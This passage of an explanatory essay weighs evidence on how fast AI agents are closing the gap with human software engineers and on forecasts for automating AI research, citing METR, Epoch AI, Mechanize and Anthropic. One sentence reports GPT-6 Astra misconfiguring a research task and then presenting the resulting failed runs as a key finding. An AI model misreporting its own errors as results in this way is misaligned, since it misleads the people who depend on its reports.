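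His results look very different from the usual measure of progress, the time horizon reported by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In late 2025 Second Thoughts put the leading figure at about two hours. Greenblatt estimates that the horizon doubled roughly every three and a half months that year and jumped again at the start of 2026, though he considers that last measurement unreliable. In March 2026 he estimated that the horizon for easily checked software that needs few new ideas was already between a month and several years. That is around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected it to be about four times.

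No single time horizon describes what a model can do. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, Greenblatt thinks the horizon is two or three times shorter than METR's. Even for easily checked software, he thinks it is much shorter if the model must succeed 90% of the time. METR's human times also come from people unfamiliar with the code. An experienced employee would often be faster, which limits what the measure shows about replacing engineers.

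Greenblatt found agents especially good at replicating existing software, where they can check their work against the original. He mentioned forthcoming results from METR and Epoch AI on such tasks, and believed better prompting and coordination would produce even stronger ones.

Mechanize's own replication test shows that having the answer available isn't always enough. In *Introducing GBA Eval*, Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu (2026) asked models to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, which is software that runs the Nintendo handheld's games on another machine. On this console, the same game and the same button presses always produce the same pictures, so the grader plays recorded button presses through the new emulator and an accurate existing one and compares every frame.

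The models had 24 hours and could consult the accurate emulator as often as they liked, but most only checked that games started. The more sophisticated models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, sometimes pressed a button to get past the opening menu, but none played a game. Their emulators typically started games well and then went wrong during play. Yang and colleagues caution that this is one test and doesn't rank models' general engineering ability. It does suggest that these agents failed to anticipate how a person would use the product, even when checking would have taken little effort.

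### Work that people have to judge

Experienced programmers reject a lot of code that passes its tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three well-known open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real problems in public software. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and they approved only 68% of the human fixes.

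The reviewers approved only 68% of the human fixes that had already been accepted, so METR adjusted for their strictness by dividing the models' approval rates by that figure. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or failed to solve the problem. The rejection of accepted human fixes also shows how hard it is to grade quality consistently, even for experts.

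The study doesn't show that models can't write acceptable code. They had one attempt and couldn't respond to criticism, which human contributors can normally do. The changes were small, and the original human fixes averaged about 17 lines. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own staff's work, including coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored the results against the standards Epoch sets for employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on those requiring judgment. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues warn that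 65% doesn't mean the job is 65% automated, since the models may have met the easier requirements and a person would still have to find and fix every fault.

The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, against 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of standard tests. Models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, which is a serious handicap on a long project because an agent can't fix flaws it doesn't recognise. These tests cover one small research organisation, and none is a months-long software project.

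The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The figure was still below 5% in mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. In November, Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The projects come from many professions, so the index doesn't measure software engineering alone. It also judges only the finished product, which reveals little about whether an agent could maintain it for the next two years.

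### Is the gap closing or moving?

The best evidence that the gap is closing comes from tests that existed before the models that now do well on them. The clearest case is the Remote Labor Index, where scores rose roughly sixteenfold in 13 months on work its designers chose for its realism. Epoch AI has removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and staff now partly automate that step. Erdil himself says that a year earlier, a list of precise requirements could make a useful software task, but models have become too good for that. After using more than 20 billion tokens on practical work, Latent Space went so far as to call GPT-6 Astra one of a class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

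On the other reading, progress on specified tasks mostly reveals the judgment that AI still lacks. Greenblatt thinks AI's judgment is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. METR found that maintainers' approval rates rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was only weakly significant. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to about 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

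The failures Mechanize lists support this second reading less strongly than they appear to. The company requires every task to expose an important weakness in current models and advises new staff to make their first ideas ten times harder, so it would keep finding failures no matter how fast the gap was closing.

For work that starts from a written brief and ends at delivery, the evidence suggests that the gap between AI agents and human engineers is closing. The case that the gap instead shifts to other work as agents improve is stronger for the years after delivery, when engineers find out which early decisions were mistakes that are hard to reverse. None of these tests lasts that long. Greenblatt's projects come closest in scale, and the code the agents wrote for them was of low quality.

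## How long it would take and what it means for automating AI research

The founders have given dates outside the essay, but most are for a different milestone from the end of software engineering. Besiroglu has said that replacing engineers will take a decade or more. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published a month before the essay, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years, or around 2045, for the full automation of remote work. He put the chance of it happening within ten years at around 30%.

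Erdil and Besiroglu also discussed dates on the Dwarkesh Podcast, whose host, Dwarkesh Patel, is an investor in Mechanize. The episode notes give their timelines as "2045+" without naming a milestone. According to Mowshowitz's critique of the interview, *You Better Mechanize*, they expected a drop-in remote worker between 2040 and 2045, though they thought AI would learn to act on its own within three to five years. No 2026 revision of these dates has come to light. Mechanize still describes software engineering as its focus and gives no date for automating it.

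Since full automation in the essay's sense requires a drop-in remote worker, Erdil's estimate is the best guide to what "surprisingly late" means.

### When AI earns as much as remote workers

Erdil measured AI's effect on the economy by the trend in revenue at Nvidia, whose chips most AI runs on. He then estimated what AI would earn if it did all remote work. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and jobs that people could do from home account for 46% of wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. The US is about a quarter of the world economy, which suggests some $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, in 2032 or 2033.

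Erdil expected growth to slow well before then. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Nvidia's growth already seemed to be slowing too. Since early 2023 it had added about $20 billion of annual revenue each quarter, so its percentage growth was shrinking. Erdil's preferred forecast had the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubled.

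The flattening did not continue. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. Over that year its annualized revenue grew by about $58 billion each quarter, nearly three times the amount Erdil described. Annualized revenue is now $463 billion and would have to double about 5.4 times to reach $20 trillion.

| Growth after November 2026 | Years to $20 trillion | Date |
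|---|---|---|
| Revenue doubles every year | 5.4 | 2032 |
| Growth rate falls 30% with each doubling | about 20 | about 2047 |
| Revenue rises by the same amount as in the past year | about 84 | about 2111 |

In the middle row, the next doubling takes 1.4 years, the one after it 2.0, and the fifth almost six. Nearly all the disagreement is about when the slowdown starts, and so far it hasn't. The companies that sell AI are growing even faster than Nvidia. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the leading ones, excluding Google's Gemini, increased their revenue 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covered. Erdil wrote that he would be surprised if the industry's revenue kept at least doubling every year for eight years, and it has done so for the first year and a half.

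Revenue is a disputed measure of how much work AI can do. Nvidia's sales could overstate it, because customers buy chips for work they hope AI will do later. They could also greatly understate it because, as Todd notes, competition from open-source models tends to push the price of AI below its value. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of the $20 trillion people now earn for it, AI revenue would be $2 trillion, only about two doublings above Nvidia's current revenue. AI could also replace every software engineer while earning much less than $20 trillion, because engineers are a small part of the remote workforce.

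### As much computing power as the world's brains

Erdil's other main argument is about inference, or running a trained model. He expects the first AI systems that can do all remote work to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people they replace. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. Erdil expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on the tasks that evolution has best equipped people to do.

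He puts a human brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second, so all the world's brains together perform roughly 10²⁵. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips managed about 4 × 10²¹, or 2,500 times less. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in 20 years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy

(3 × 10²⁰ × 10¹³) ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year) ≈ 10²⁶ operations a second

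which is ten times the total for human brains. Erdil calls this a good default point at which to expect AI's work to matter more to the economy than people's.

The calculation gives much less reason to expect a long wait for the automation of software engineering. On the same assumption, replacing ten million engineers would take 10²² operations a second, only two and a half times what Nvidia's chips could do at the end of 2024. The calculation implies a long wait only if an AI that can replace engineers must also replace all other workers at the same time.

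Mowshowitz also disputes the premise. He argues that a person's brain has the same computing power for tasks that evolution refined over millions of years as for tasks that people invented recently. If people are much better at the older tasks, the reason must be better algorithms, and AI developers can improve algorithms without waiting for more chips. Erdil's best reply is that AI wasn't unusually productive in practice. In early 2025 the industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100, then a standard Nvidia AI chip. That was close to the world's economic output per person. Revenue per chip had not grown since ChatGPT came out, even though models had become far more capable.

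### Why automated coding might not be enough

Forecasts of full automation within a few years usually rely on a software-only singularity, in which AI software improves faster and faster without matching growth in computing hardware. In this scenario, AI becomes superhuman at coding and research before it can do most other jobs. It then automates its own development, and each improved model speeds up work on the next.

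Erdil doesn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate than other remote jobs, because it has the same messy parts. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, waiting for results and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the week's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even instant coding would only double the pace. By mid-2026 Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa of METR argues that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because research takes computing power as well as labour.

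Erdil's second reason for doubt is that AI research needs computing power. Researchers have to test their ideas, and many of the most important innovations work only at large scale, so a laboratory can't discover them with small experiments. A million automated researchers sharing one data centre would soon have to wait for chips. On the podcast, the founders also argued that AI's major advances had depended on increasing computing power about ten-billion-fold in ten years, and that perhaps only another thousandfold increase was still easy to achieve.

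Erdil admits that these arguments are "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the decade to 2035, algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for at least a few months in a row while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. He also thinks that if his arguments fail, a software-only singularity is about as likely as not. Together, the two estimates imply roughly a one-in-five chance that his arguments fail. By Mowshowitz's account, Besiroglu went further on the podcast and thought a singularity would be quite likely if human-level AI arrived by 2027, because AI would have got that far without an enormous amount of computing power.

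Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in models' abilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is less than a fifth of what Mechanize's founders had assumed for leading models in 2025. Progress therefore depends less on ever-larger training runs than they thought. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports Erdil's point about experiments.

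### Faster research while people are still needed

AI can speed up researchers without replacing them. Mowshowitz complains that the founders dismiss the effect of automating 50%, 90% or 98% of a job while people do the rest. If AI did 90% of the work almost instantly, one person could do what ten did before. He also objects to their claim that a shortage of good reasoning isn't holding the economy back, arguing that better reasoning is how people get around most other obstacles.

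Part of AI research also suits today's agents especially well. Greenblatt found that they do best on large projects whose results they can check themselves, and much of model development has a numerical result. For example, pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, and Kaplan notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. An agent can try a change, measure the loss and try again. But pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of the RL stage that follows, and a laboratory can't use a low loss to decide which research question to pursue next.

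The best evidence on how much faster research has become is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined employee surveys, test results for released and unreleased models, and the company's figures on computing power and staffing. METR estimates that since October 2025 the company's models have improved on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

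The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure. The acceleration could plausibly have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but traced it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

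Erdil did not expect algorithmic progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. METR's central estimate, if roughly right, is direct evidence against that claim, since in August 2026 Claude still led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

The estimate is less damaging to his claim about computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much extra research labour a doubling of progress would require. Models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before to double the total. She then assumes that labour (L) and computing power for experiments (K) matter equally, so that research output is

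R = √(L × K)

With K unchanged, L has to rise fourfold for R to double and ninefold for R to triple. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold from their internal models.

On these assumptions, researchers need ten times the labour to double overall progress because their experiments still compete for the same chips. The tenfold acceleration in algorithms that Erdil considers unlikely would take a hundred times the labour, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. But the tenfold labour figure comes from a simple formula, not a measurement, and is hard to reconcile with an estimate from earlier in the year. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times in early 2026. The two estimates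 don't measure quite the same thing, but either AI's contribution grew enormously within months or at least one of them is badly wrong.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that runaway progress will follow. A twofold acceleration rules out the most extreme view, that extra labour achieves almost nothing without more chips. A shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that finding.

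Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and on 10 November it said it had. Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones, so the announcement adds less to METR's findings than it might seem.

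### Forecasts for 2027

METR's findings surprised even forecasters who expected rapid progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) judged in August 2025 that AI was advancing somewhat, but not much, faster than its historical rate. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

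The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecast within days. Its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously given a 50% chance of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the group's members now think such a researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They calculate from METR's figures that AI already makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of their scenario. Todd reached a similar date by extending Anthropic's index of AI-led research, projecting that Claude will be close to fully automating that research by the end of 2027. Both forecasts depend heavily on less than a year of data from one company.

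They also concern an easier milestone than Mechanize's. Lifland and colleagues define the Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A company could reach that point and still do better with people and AI together, so it would keep its engineers. Their earlier "Automated Coder" milestone is easier still because it covers only coding.

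The gap between automating research and fully automating engineering might still be short. Automated researchers could build the missing training environments or find a more efficient learning algorithm, and either would remove the main cause of the delay the essay predicts. Erdil argues that the gap would be longer because automated researchers would still need chips for their experiments and data from real workplaces, which they couldn't get by thinking faster.
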